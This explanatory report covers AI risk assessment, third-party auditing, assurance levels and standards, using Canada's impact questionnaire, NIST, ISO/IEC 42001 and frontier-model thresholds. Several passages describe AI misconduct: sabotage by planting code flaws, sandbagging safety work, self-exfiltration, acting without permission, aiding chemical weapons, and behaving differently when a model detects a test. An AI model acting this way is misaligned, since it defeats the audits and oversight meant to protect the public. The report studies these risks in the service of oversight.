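# Risk assessment and third-party auditing of AI systems, and how governments could fund them

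## What AI risk assessments and audits are

An AI risk assessment is a structured judgement of what harm an AI system could do, how likely and how severe that harm is, and whether the safeguards are adequate. An AI audit checks a system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. A company can do both itself, but since the 2010s researchers, legislators and more recently some AI companies have argued that an outsider should do at least part of the checking. This requires deciding what criteria the outsider uses, what they may see, who vouches for their competence and who pays them.

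People who supply such checks call their work assurance, a term from accountancy. Investors can rely on a company's figures because an independent accountancy firm has examined them. An independent report on the UK government's website applies the same reasoning to AI. It argues that rules about how companies should use AI are not enough unless people also have trustworthy information on whether companies follow them.

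### The terms, in two cases

Two examples of AI systems that might be assessed or audited are a hiring tool and a frontier model. An employer buys the hiring tool from a software supplier and uses it to score job applicants from their CVs and cover letters. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models, which its developer trains and then offers to the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier as long as its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Laws usually define frontier models by the amount of computing power used to train them.

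The employer begins with a *risk assessment*. The UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) recommends listing what could go wrong, what would make each problem less likely or less harmful, and which risks the employer will accept. For example, a tool that learned from past hiring decisions may repeat old prejudices, and one that marks down gaps in employment will disadvantage parents and carers. For the frontier model, the list is longer and vaguer. Brundage and colleagues sort it into deliberate misuse (such as cyberattacks), unintended behaviour, theft of the model or of users' data, and social effects such as addiction to a chatbot. No fixed set of rules exists for checking these risks. RTAU (2021), a UK government unit then called the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, treats this open-endedness as characteristic of risk assessment. It says the assessor needs considerable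 judgement to decide which risks to consider, and that outsiders can help, but the assessor does not strictly have to be independent.

An *impact assessment* is a risk assessment that focuses on the people a system affects, and the organisation that deploys the system usually completes it. In one example from the recruitment guidance, an employer who plans to buy a chatbot for applicants realises that visually impaired people may struggle with it, chooses one that can read its text aloud, and asks visually impaired users during the pilot whether that solved the problem. A frontier developer cannot foresee every clinic or bank that will build on its model, so those deployers have to do the assessments themselves. They still depend on the developer, however. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited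 the underlying model.

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and its result depends on the conditions of the test. In another of the guidance's examples, a tool for ranking candidates performs 20% worse in the employer's pilot than in the tests the supplier had shown before the sale, and the supplier suspects the way the employer labels its data. For frontier models, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues. Even a good score is only evidence, and assessors need a criterion to decide whether it is a pass or a fail. According to *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, it is also notoriously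 difficult to construct tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

An *audit* checks something against requirements that exist before the auditor starts. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for this field, defines it as gathering information about an object and determining objectively how far it meets those requirements. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) gives the example of a hiring tool. An outside auditor agrees the scope with the company's staff, obtains data and access to the system, and measures whom the tool lets through. The auditor finds that the tool favours candidates from a certain area. Addresses can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability, so the preference may amount to discrimination even though the tool never sees those traits.

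Brundage and colleagues define an audit of a frontier developer as using non-public information to verify particular claims, such as how much computing power the developer used in training, and to evaluate the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit covers the whole company because a model can cause harm or be stolen before any customer uses it.

In everyday usage, "audit" has a looser meaning. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) uses "algorithmic audit" for four different activities: technical tests of a system's inputs and outputs, checks that a team has completed its required processes, inspections by regulators over time, and studies of a system's wider effects on society. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers to call a product team's examination of its own product an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise rather than an audit.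 Readers therefore learn little from a headline that a company "has had an audit" unless they also know who the auditor was and which criteria applied.

A further step is *certification*, which ISO/IEC defines as a third party's statement that the object has met the requirements. When the supplier makes that statement about its own product, it is called a declaration. The supplier of the hiring tool could seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, but this would cover the supplier's management and would not show that the tool treats applicants fairly. The body that issued a certificate can repeat its checks, and suspend or withdraw the certificate if the object no longer passes. Keeping certificates current is a serious difficulty with frontier models. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, or to the software around it, can make an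 audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, and they want certificates to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

*Accreditation* is an assessment of the auditor or certifier, rather than of the hiring tool or the model. The accrediting body attests that the auditor or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of work. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service does this for many trades. Frontier auditors had no such programme in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues recommended that the field set one up.

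All of these activities can contribute to a *conformity assessment*, which ISO/IEC defines broadly as demonstrating that an object meets specified requirements. In product law, the term usually means the procedure a maker must complete before putting a product on sale.

### First, second and third parties

The standards bodies classify checks by who performs them. A first party provides what is being checked, or is itself what is being checked. Examples are a supplier testing its own hiring tool and a developer testing its own model. A second party has an interest as a user, such as an employer who tries the tool before buying it. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

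Under the exact ISO/IEC wording, even an outside consultant does first-party work when auditing a company on its behalf and under its control. ISO/IEC also lists regulators that protect consumers as second parties, because they represent users. Writers on AI seldom follow the standard that far, and Brundage and colleagues cite the two government testing bodies as examples of third-party assessment. The definition of independence matters more for funding. It requires freedom from another organisation's control or authority but does not mention fees, so an auditor can count as a third party even if it depends for its income on the company it audits. The auditor's independence is also open to question in the hiring example above, since the auditor helps the developers correct the bias it found and would be judging partly its own work if it came back the next year.

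Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to trust developers to assess their own AI systems. First, a frontier developer is racing for capability, speed and market position while also deciding whether its own product is too dangerous to release, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their questions or approve early. Second, even a well-intentioned developer can miss risks, because close-knit teams tend to silence their own doubts and explain away warnings, and the developer may lack the expertise to foresee what its model will do when strangers use it. The public seems to share this distrust, though the evidence is limited. *What is AI assurance*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, summarises focus groups in which the 35 participants distrusted checks by profit-seeking developers alone.

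Self-assessment still has advantages, because insiders know the system and can test it long before outsiders hear of it. Diakopoulos says the value of an internal audit depends on how much power and independence the auditing unit has within the company. Brundage and colleagues describe a resulting dilemma in which the company has access to the system but lacks credibility, while outsiders are often credible but lack access.

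Developers of frontier models often cannot publish all the evidence that the public would need to check their claims. Some of it is a trade secret, and some is dangerous to release. Developers already withhold details of how their models might contribute to chemical or biological weapons, and a precise description of a safeguard can help an attacker get round it. Some models run only inside the company, where the public cannot test them. Much of the material would also mean little to a reader without training. An auditor can instead read the confidential evidence under strict terms and publish a conclusion, as financial auditors do. The public must then trust the auditor in place of the evidence, so it matters a great deal who authorises auditors and who pays them.

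### From rule to consequence

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, describes the usual sequence for products. It starts with a requirement. Someone gathers evidence by test, inspection or audit, and someone decides from that evidence whether the product meets the requirement. A formal statement follows, and later checks keep it valid. Public oversight of AI also needs a rule at the start that makes the requirement binding and a consequence at the end for those who fall short. Every step costs money, and the payer is not always the same.

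| Link | Hiring tool | Frontier model | Who typically pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | A ban on discrimination against applicants | A duty to manage catastrophic risks | Taxpayers |
| Criteria | Which groups to compare, and how large a gap is acceptable | The developer's own written safety rules, plus any standards the law names | Standards bodies and their members, companies, taxpayers |
| Assessment | The employer's impact assessment and the supplier's tests | The developer's risk assessment and evaluations | The company |
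| Audit | An outsider measures the tool's results | An outsider checks claims against internal records | Usually the audited company |
| Report | Findings for the employer and supplier, perhaps a public summary | A full version for the board and perhaps a regulator, a redacted one for the public | Whoever pays for the audit |
| Consequence | Repair, withdrawal or a fine | Repair, delay or a penalty | The company for the repair; taxpayers or a levy on the industry for the regulator |

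If one link in this chain is weak, good work on the others does not compensate. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. If the standard covers only the electrical safety of the cord, even a flawless test won't show whether the heating element is safe. New York City's 2021 law mandating audits of hiring tools may have had a similar problem. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the law is too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

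Diakopoulos stresses that an audit produces information but does not guarantee that anyone will be held to account. For that, a regulator, a court, a customer or the press has to understand the findings and act on them. Accountants have long known of a related problem, the "expectations gap" between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the more limited job that auditors do.

### A short history

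Academics and journalists carried out the first algorithmic audits in the 2010s. They tested systems already in use from the outside, without being hired or invited to do so. They reverse-engineered the systems, collected data from volunteers, or set up fake users, called "sock puppets", and recorded how the systems treated them. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a US news organisation, compared the scores that a program called COMPAS had given to defendants in a Florida county with the defendants' later arrests. They found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The vendor replied that its product did well under a different definition of fairness. Neither side could settle the dispute because there were no agreed criteria.

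In 2019 Democrats in both houses of the US Congress introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to require large companies to carry out impact assessments of their automated decision systems. Congress passed neither this bill nor the revised versions introduced in 2022 and 2023. The bills would have left most of the assessment to the companies. New York City's law on hiring tools went further by requiring audits.

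Attention then moved up the supply chain, from tools that make decisions about people to the developers of general-purpose models. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recommended safety testing and evaluations for frontier models, and the UK set up the first state-backed institute to carry them out. Researchers could study a deployed system without anyone's permission, but outsiders need an invitation or a legal right of access to examine a model before its release.

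### Where things stand in December 2026

Both kinds of entry now exist in an early form. Illinois has mandated audits of frontier developers from 2028, and California has set up a framework for authorising auditors. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, with no deadline for the auditors to finish. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

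There is no agreement yet on what kind of outsider should assess AI systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology lists current proposals, including private "independent verification organisations" that would certify models, a single independent testing body, a government office that approves systems before release, and assessors stationed inside the companies. Audit methods are also underdeveloped. In January, Brundage and colleagues proposed four grades of frontier audit. The lowest grade matched the best practice at the time, and they considered the top two not yet feasible.

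## How risk assessments are done

Risk assessors in most fields start with a *hazard*, anything that could cause harm. They then judge likelihood, severity and safeguards in turn, and decide whether they can accept the remaining risk. Public Safety Canada's *All Hazards Risk Assessment Methodology Guidelines 2011-2012*, a manual for emergency planners, sets out the same sequence as risk identification, analysis, evaluation and treatment.

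Textbooks combine likelihood and severity into a single figure, the expected harm:

expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first harm over some period, s₁ is its severity, and so on for every harm on the assessor's list. Suppose a government department wants an AI system that reads applications for a disability benefit and recommends whether to pay. The department receives 10,000 applications a year, the system causes 2% of them to be wrongly refused, and each wrongful refusal costs the applicant $3,000. Wrongful refusals then add 10,000 × 0.02 × $3,000 = $600,000 a year to the sum. If there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a medical records leak that would cost $50 million, that adds another $50,000. If officers recheck every refusal and catch half the errors, the total risk falls from $650,000 to $350,000 a year, and the department can compare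 that reduction with the officers' wages.

The sum doesn't reflect whether a harm can be repaired or how harms are distributed. A guaranteed loss of $50,000 counts the same as the leak, although the department could easily make up the loss and might never be able to repair the damage from the leak. The sum is also the same whether the 200 wrongful refusals fall on applicants at random or all on people with one rare illness.

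Assessors of AI systems often face a more basic difficulty, which is that they do not know the probabilities. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from long records of similar houses, but a new AI system has no such record. A pilot could supply the 2% in the example, but only for the kinds of applicant who took part. An AI system's errors also tend to occur together, because it repeats the same mistake in every similar file, whereas forty officers would each make different mistakes.

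Probabilities are even harder to estimate for frontier models because nobody has a record of how often such models help someone build a biological weapon, developers replace their models every few months, and attackers adapt to the safeguards. If a catastrophe would cost $1 billion, its expected harm is $1 million at a probability of 1 in 1,000 and $10,000 at 1 in 100,000. The evidence may not be good enough to tell which probability is closer to the truth. AI assessors therefore mostly use something other than probabilities. The Canadian government uses points, and frontier developers use capability thresholds.

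### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they start using an automated decision system. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the requirement has applied to new systems since April 2020. The assessment is an online questionnaire, and its score determines which precautions the department must take.

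The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026) has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. According to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments must state, for example, whether the algorithm is hard to explain, how long the effects of a decision could last, and how serious it would be if the system wrongly overlooked someone. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness (such as records of each decision and a way to appeal) and privacy.

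The points from the risk questions add up to the *raw impact score*. The department deducts 15% from this score if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), and nothing otherwise. The result, as a percentage of 169, places the project at Level I (up to 25%), Level II (26–50%), Level III (51–75%) or Level IV (76–100%).

The disability-benefit system might score as follows. The maximums are the Secretariat's, and the scores are invented.

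| Area | Maximum | Benefit system |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13 |
| System | 17 | 7 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 55 | 32 |
| **Raw impact score** | **169** | **95** |
| Consultations | 10 | 8 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 67 | 57 |
| **Mitigation score** | **77** | **65** |

The raw score of 95 is 56% of the maximum, which puts the project at Level III. The mitigation score of 65 is 84% of its maximum, so the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The result is 80.75, or 48% of the maximum, which lowers the project to Level II. If the mitigation score had been 61, or 79%, the department would have received no deduction, just as if it had scored zero, and the project would have stayed at Level III. The deduction changes the level only when the raw score is slightly above a boundary. For the boundary between Levels II and III,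 that means raw scores from 87 to about 99.

A change of level matters because the duties differ. The main ones, as they stood in the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, were these:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
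| Notice to the people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, and a public description of the system | As Level III |
| Explanation | General, on a website | To each person refused | As Level II | As Level II |
| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human | A human |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with a check that staff complete them |
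| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department could publish the specifications of a Level II to IV system in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed notice at every level and a log of complaints and of cases in which staff overrule the system. The government amended the directive in June 2025, so some of its details have probably changed.

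Under the 2023 duties, dropping from Level III to Level II would mean that the benefit system no longer needs a human to make the final decision or a senior official's approval. At the design stage, the department would get this lower level for safeguards it has only planned. The 2025 wording reflects this, using "Will you" in the design-phase questions and "Have you" in the implementation questions. Departments must complete the questionnaire again before launch to confirm that their first answers match the system they built.

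Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a prototype assistant that helps staff clear a backlog of pay cases. The team reported a raw score of 54 and a mitigation score of 37, which earned a deduction that lowered the total to 46 and put the project at Level II. In an older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the maximum raw score was 126 and the maximum mitigation score was 46. If the team used that version, 37 was the lowest mitigation score that earned the deduction, although the project would have been at Level II without it.

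Readers need to know which version of the Algorithmic Impact Assessment produced each score before they compare scores. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one Employment Insurance tool list a raw score of 30 as Level I, while those for another list 27 as Level II. The most likely explanation is that the two teams used different scales.

### The NIST framework

In the United States, NIST took a different approach in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. The framework is a voluntary guide without scores or levels, and it sorts the work into four functions:

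- **Govern:** the organisation decides who is responsible for AI risks, how staff should report them and how much risk it will tolerate.
- **Map:** it describes what the system is for, where people will use it, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** it tests the system for those problems and keeps tracking them after launch.
- **Manage:** it ranks the risks, decides which to reduce, accept or avoid, and prepares for failures.

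In the benefit example, Govern would include naming an official who can stop the system, and Map would include noticing that some applicants have rare conditions that seldom appear in the training data. Measure would mean comparing error rates between illnesses. Under Manage, the department might send all applications involving rare conditions straight to an officer. NIST expects organisations to repeat Map, Measure and Manage, and to continue Govern throughout.

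The framework suits many kinds of organisation because NIST lets each one decide how much risk is acceptable. This also makes it hard to fail, since two departments could both follow it faithfully while one tolerates 1% wrongful refusals and the other 5%. Organisations that want a certificate need a standard that an auditor can check them against, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers management systems.

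NIST had planned to seek formal comments on the framework by 2028. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those deletions would not require changing the four functions.

### Capability thresholds for frontier models

Frontier developers concentrate on a narrower class of harm, and legislators have begun to define it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

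- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a substantially similar form, unless the other source is a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models). It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm from combining the model with other software if the model did not contribute materially.

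From 2028, large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out their rules for assessing and reducing such risks. They must explain in it how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how they apply safeguards when a model may have those capabilities, and how they review both before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went through a similar process for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* from February 2026 and the technical document released with the model together describe the steps.

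The assessor describes a threat scenario, which is a specific way the model could lead to a catastrophe. In Anthropic's scenario, a model with wide access inside an organisation, such as an AI company, tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions and makes a later disaster more likely. It might plant hidden flaws in code, quietly do poor work on safety research, or copy itself to computers outside the company's control.

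**Capability threshold.** The developer then decides how capable a model must be before this scenario calls for stronger precautions. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. A threshold lets the developer avoid estimating the probability of sabotage directly. If the model cannot do what the scenario requires, the probability is close to zero, whatever the model's tendencies. If it can, the developer needs another argument that the model is safe.

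To test a model, developers usually give it tasks that a dangerous model could do and a safe one could not. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance and the model did not deliberately underperform. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that the tests could no longer show it was below the threshold, so the company relied mainly on a survey of its staff. None of the 16 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tooling. This is weak evidence for an important judgement, because the group was small and everyone in it worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

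**Safeguard.** Once a developer can barely rule out the capability, it has to rely more on the model's behaviour and on controls around it. Anthropic's testers looked for signs of coherent dangerous goals and found none, and the company monitored how its own staff used the model. But the model sometimes took risky actions without asking permission. In some tests where it operated a computer through the screen, it knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons.

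Anthropic judged the overall risk of sabotage to be "very low but not negligible" and deployed the model. The missing probabilities matter most for this decision. Someone who would accept a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe but not a 1-in-1,000 chance cannot tell from "very low" whether they would have made the same decision.

### Self-scoring and missing harms

In both the Canadian and the frontier case, the organisation that wants to use or sell the system also fills in the assessment. It therefore has many chances to judge the system leniently, without necessarily being dishonest.

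The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because departments get no credit for safeguards they are unsure about. But for risk questions, a team that has not investigated a danger can end up with a lower impact level than a team that has investigated and found it.

Staff at Public Services and Procurement Canada scored the pay assistant themselves. They answered that the people affected were particularly vulnerable and that the project was under intense public scrutiny, and each answer added three points. Yet they rated the effect on individuals' economic interests as "little to no impact", the lowest option, for a tool meant to help correct people's pay. They saw no effect on privacy because the system used synthetic data, but they also answered that it would take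 personal information as input. They may have had the prototype in mind for one answer and the finished system for the other. On health and well-being they chose "moderate impact", which added two risk points, but the reasons they gave were all benefits, such as less repetitive work for the staff.

Peer review could catch such problems. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that projects at Levels II, III and IV need it, but a project wrongly scored at Level I does not get reviewed. Reviewers also need a standard to judge the answers against. A witness who had worked on the directive recalled in parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca that departments kept looking for the standard they had to meet, and that nobody had developed one. Officials seem aware that the tool is imperfect. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reported that the team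 in charge called it a work in progress, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed the scoring as a topic for later reviews.

Frontier developers have even more freedom, because they choose the thresholds as well as the answers. Illinois requires developers to define thresholds but does not specify how low they should be. A developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The required outside audits will check whether a developer has followed the rules, including its own framework, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass. One argument for this freedom is that legislators do not know which test score makes a model dangerous, and a number written into law could be out of date before it took effect. Published thresholds at least let outsiders compare companies.

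The assessment leaves out other harms because they do not fit its definitions. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, this would not count as a catastrophic risk under the Illinois definition, because there would be no single incident. The definition also covers cyberattacks only if they happen without meaningful human oversight. An attack that cost $2 billion would seem to fall outside it if a criminal closely directed the model throughout, unless the model had also evaded someone's control. Developers can still assess such cases voluntarily, and other laws may apply, but the duty to assess catastrophic risk does not clearly cover them.

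The Canadian form covers a wider range of effects, including those on dignity, health, income and the environment, but someone still has to decide what counts as an impact. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2023) describe impacts as something the participants in an assessment construct together. The impacts they record may therefore differ from the harm people actually suffer, especially if those people did not take part.

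In a street-camera pilot in San José, California, companies used street images to train software that detected potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles in which people were living. An engineer assessing a road maintenance tool might not have listed homeless people among those affected. According to Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the city's digital privacy office had anticipated objections and was already working with the institute on a process to let community organisations respond to the pilot and influence its scope. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) treats harms and redress as one component of an impact assessment and warns that each component can fail in its own way.

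Defenders of self-assessment can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that it is worth doing, partly because it happens early. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wants departments to complete the questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase, when changes are still easy to make. On the pay-assistant form, using several data sources added four points, and so did using personal information. A team that sees its project heading for Level III can ask whether it needs all that data. Even if the team only wants to avoid the extra duties, applicants are safer if it collects less personal information. An auditor who arrives after launch can find the same problem, but by then the department may have signed contracts and trained its staff.

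They also argue that an assessment leaves a record. Outsiders can spot the contradictions in the pay-assistant form only because the department had to write down its reasons and the government publishes the forms. Departments must also be ready to supply documents that support their answers on request. In November 2024 Canadian officials proposed that peer reviewers examine the assessment as well as the system, so that the scoring would be checked a second time.

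Illinois will require similar records for frontier models. When large developers release a new model, they will have to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They will also have to send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. Developers may redact trade secrets and dangerous details from what they publish, but they will have to keep the unredacted information for five years, and an auditor can compare it with what they told the public.

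## The standards that auditors check against

An audit needs criteria set before it begins. Suppose an auditor examines the disability-benefit system described earlier and finds that it leads to wrongful refusals for 2% of applicants. The department may reply that its officers used to make more mistakes, and a patients' charity may argue that nobody should lose an income to a software error. Unless someone set a limit in advance, the auditor can report the 2% but cannot say whether the system passed. Fixed criteria also prevent the department from choosing the measure on which it does best after seeing the results.

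### Process, outcome and promise

A *process standard* requires an organisation to follow a procedure, such as testing for errors and recording the results. An *outcome standard* limits what the system may do, for example by setting a maximum error rate. Auditors can also check a company against its own *published promises*, such as a frontier developer's written rules for when it will delay a release.

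The same system can pass on one of these and fail on another. Suppose the department has to test its error rates every three months, may wrongly refuse at most 1% of applicants, and has told the public that an officer rechecks every refusal. An auditor might find the following:

| Criterion | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Process: test error rates every three months and report them to a senior official | Four tests in the past year, each with a signed report | Pass |
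| Outcome: wrongly refuse no more than 1% of applicants | 2% wrongly refused | Fail |
| Promise: an officer rechecks every refusal | Officers rechecked 2,700 of 3,000 refusals | Fail |

The department meets a standard for process because it measured its errors carefully, even though there were too many of them. A small supplier with an accurate system but no paperwork would fail it.

Process standards are popular because the same standard can cover a benefit system, a chatbot and a medical scanner. An outcome standard needs a separate limit for each, and someone has to choose that limit and a way to measure whether the system meets it. A company's own promises are easy to tailor to its work, but the company decides how demanding they are. For example, a promise only to "consider" delaying a dangerous model is almost impossible to break.

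Regulators can reduce this problem by prescribing what the promises must cover. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers write their own Safety and Security Frameworks. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer must use its framework to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. The developer must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". An auditor can easily check whether a named person holds each responsibility, but whether the culture is healthy is much more a matter of opinion.

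### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a process standard for organisations that develop or use AI. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the organisation's policies and routines for handling AI. The organisation decides which activities the system covers, assesses risks and effects on people, trains staff, audits itself and corrects problems. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from. The organisation selects the ones it needs and must justify leaving out the others.

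Before issuing a certificate, an outside body reads the company's documents, interviews staff and samples the records. It normally returns every year and repeats the full audit after three years. The certificate is evidence that the routines exist and that people follow them. This is useful to know about a supplier, because a company that keeps no record of complaints or of changes to its models is unlikely to notice when a model starts to fail.

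But like the NIST framework, the standard lets each organisation decide how much error or unfairness it will tolerate. One supplier might withdraw a hiring tool when the pass rates of men and women differ by five percentage points, while another tolerates a gap of twenty. Both can hold the certificate as long as they follow their own rules. The certificate may also cover only part of a company, so a buyer has to check that the product came from that part.

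### Reasonable and limited assurance

Once the criteria are set, an auditor must still decide how much evidence is enough. Financial auditors use two standard levels of assurance. *Reasonable assurance* is used for a company's annual audit. The auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion that the accounts are right in all material respects. An error is material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. *Limited assurance* is common for half-yearly figures. The auditor mostly asks questions and looks for numbers that don't fit, then concludes that nothing has come to light to suggest a material error.

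Accountants use the same two levels for claims outside the accounts, such as a factory's carbon emissions, and could use them for AI. Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses at least 99% of requests for help with making chemical weapons. For limited assurance, an auditor might ask staff how they ran the test, read the results, check the arithmetic and follow up anything odd. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also need to rerun part of the test, write new requests, look at how staff graded borderline answers and confirm that the developer tested the version the public uses.

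Readers can easily mistake a limited conclusion for a finding that nothing is wrong. "Nothing came to our attention" is weak evidence if the auditor did not look very hard, so the report has to describe the auditor's work as well as the conclusion. The AI Assurance Levels proposed for frontier developers also grade audits by how much confidence they deserve.

Neither limited nor reasonable assurance would let an auditor confirm that a model is safe. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance outside financial accounts, allows auditors to accept a job only if suitable criteria exist, and there are no agreed criteria for a safe model. An auditor can give an opinion on a developer's claim that its model refuses 99% of harmful requests, if the developer defines which requests count and what a refusal is. Even reasonable assurance would then cover only that claim, which may be a poor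 measure of how dangerous the model is.

### Whether a test measures the risk

An attacker can keep rewording a request. If each wording has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The developer's 99% figure is correct for single requests, but it doesn't measure the risk from people who keep trying.

Researchers who design tests call this a problem of *validity*, which is how well a score measures what it is meant to measure. In the benefit example, the department might test the system on old files and count an answer as correct when it matches the officer's decision. If officers used to wrongly refuse people with a rare illness, a system that repeats their mistake would be marked correct. A biology exam has a similar weakness as a test of whether a model could help build a weapon. A model may pass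 because the questions were in its training data, or it may answer textbook questions well and still be useless to a novice in a laboratory. A model that fails might still help a great deal with one practical step that the exam left out.

Such problems also affect tools that organisations buy to check their AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a World Privacy Forum estimate that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

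Some models are also harder to audit because they may behave differently when they detect a test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars had software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Its engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could learn a similar habit without anyone intending it, if its developer rewarded good behaviour mostly in artificial scenarios during training. Frontier models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, but a model that doesn't write this may still have noticed the same clues.

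Test results can be much weaker evidence when a model recognises that it is being tested. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 realistic scenarios, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of such cases. But if the model recognised 900 of the scenarios as tests, and behaves differently when it does, only the other 100 provide evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to about 3%. The auditor usually doesn't know which 100 to count.

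Auditors can build scenarios from records of real use and compare test results with what happens after release. They can also ask the developer for evidence that systems with better scores have caused less harm. For the benefit system, a year of appeals would provide some of that evidence. Catastrophic risks have no such record, so an audit that relies on tests alone is least reliable for those risks.

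### Europe's harmonised standards

The European Union is making the largest attempt to give AI assessors common criteria. Its AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. The Act states these duties in general terms. For example, it requires a system's accuracy to be "appropriate", but companies need more detail than that to know what to build.

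Under EU product law since 1985, legislators have written the essential requirements, and private standards organisations have filled in the technical detail in *harmonised standards*. For AI, the European Commission asked two such organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards, and they gave the work to a joint committee called JTC 21. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

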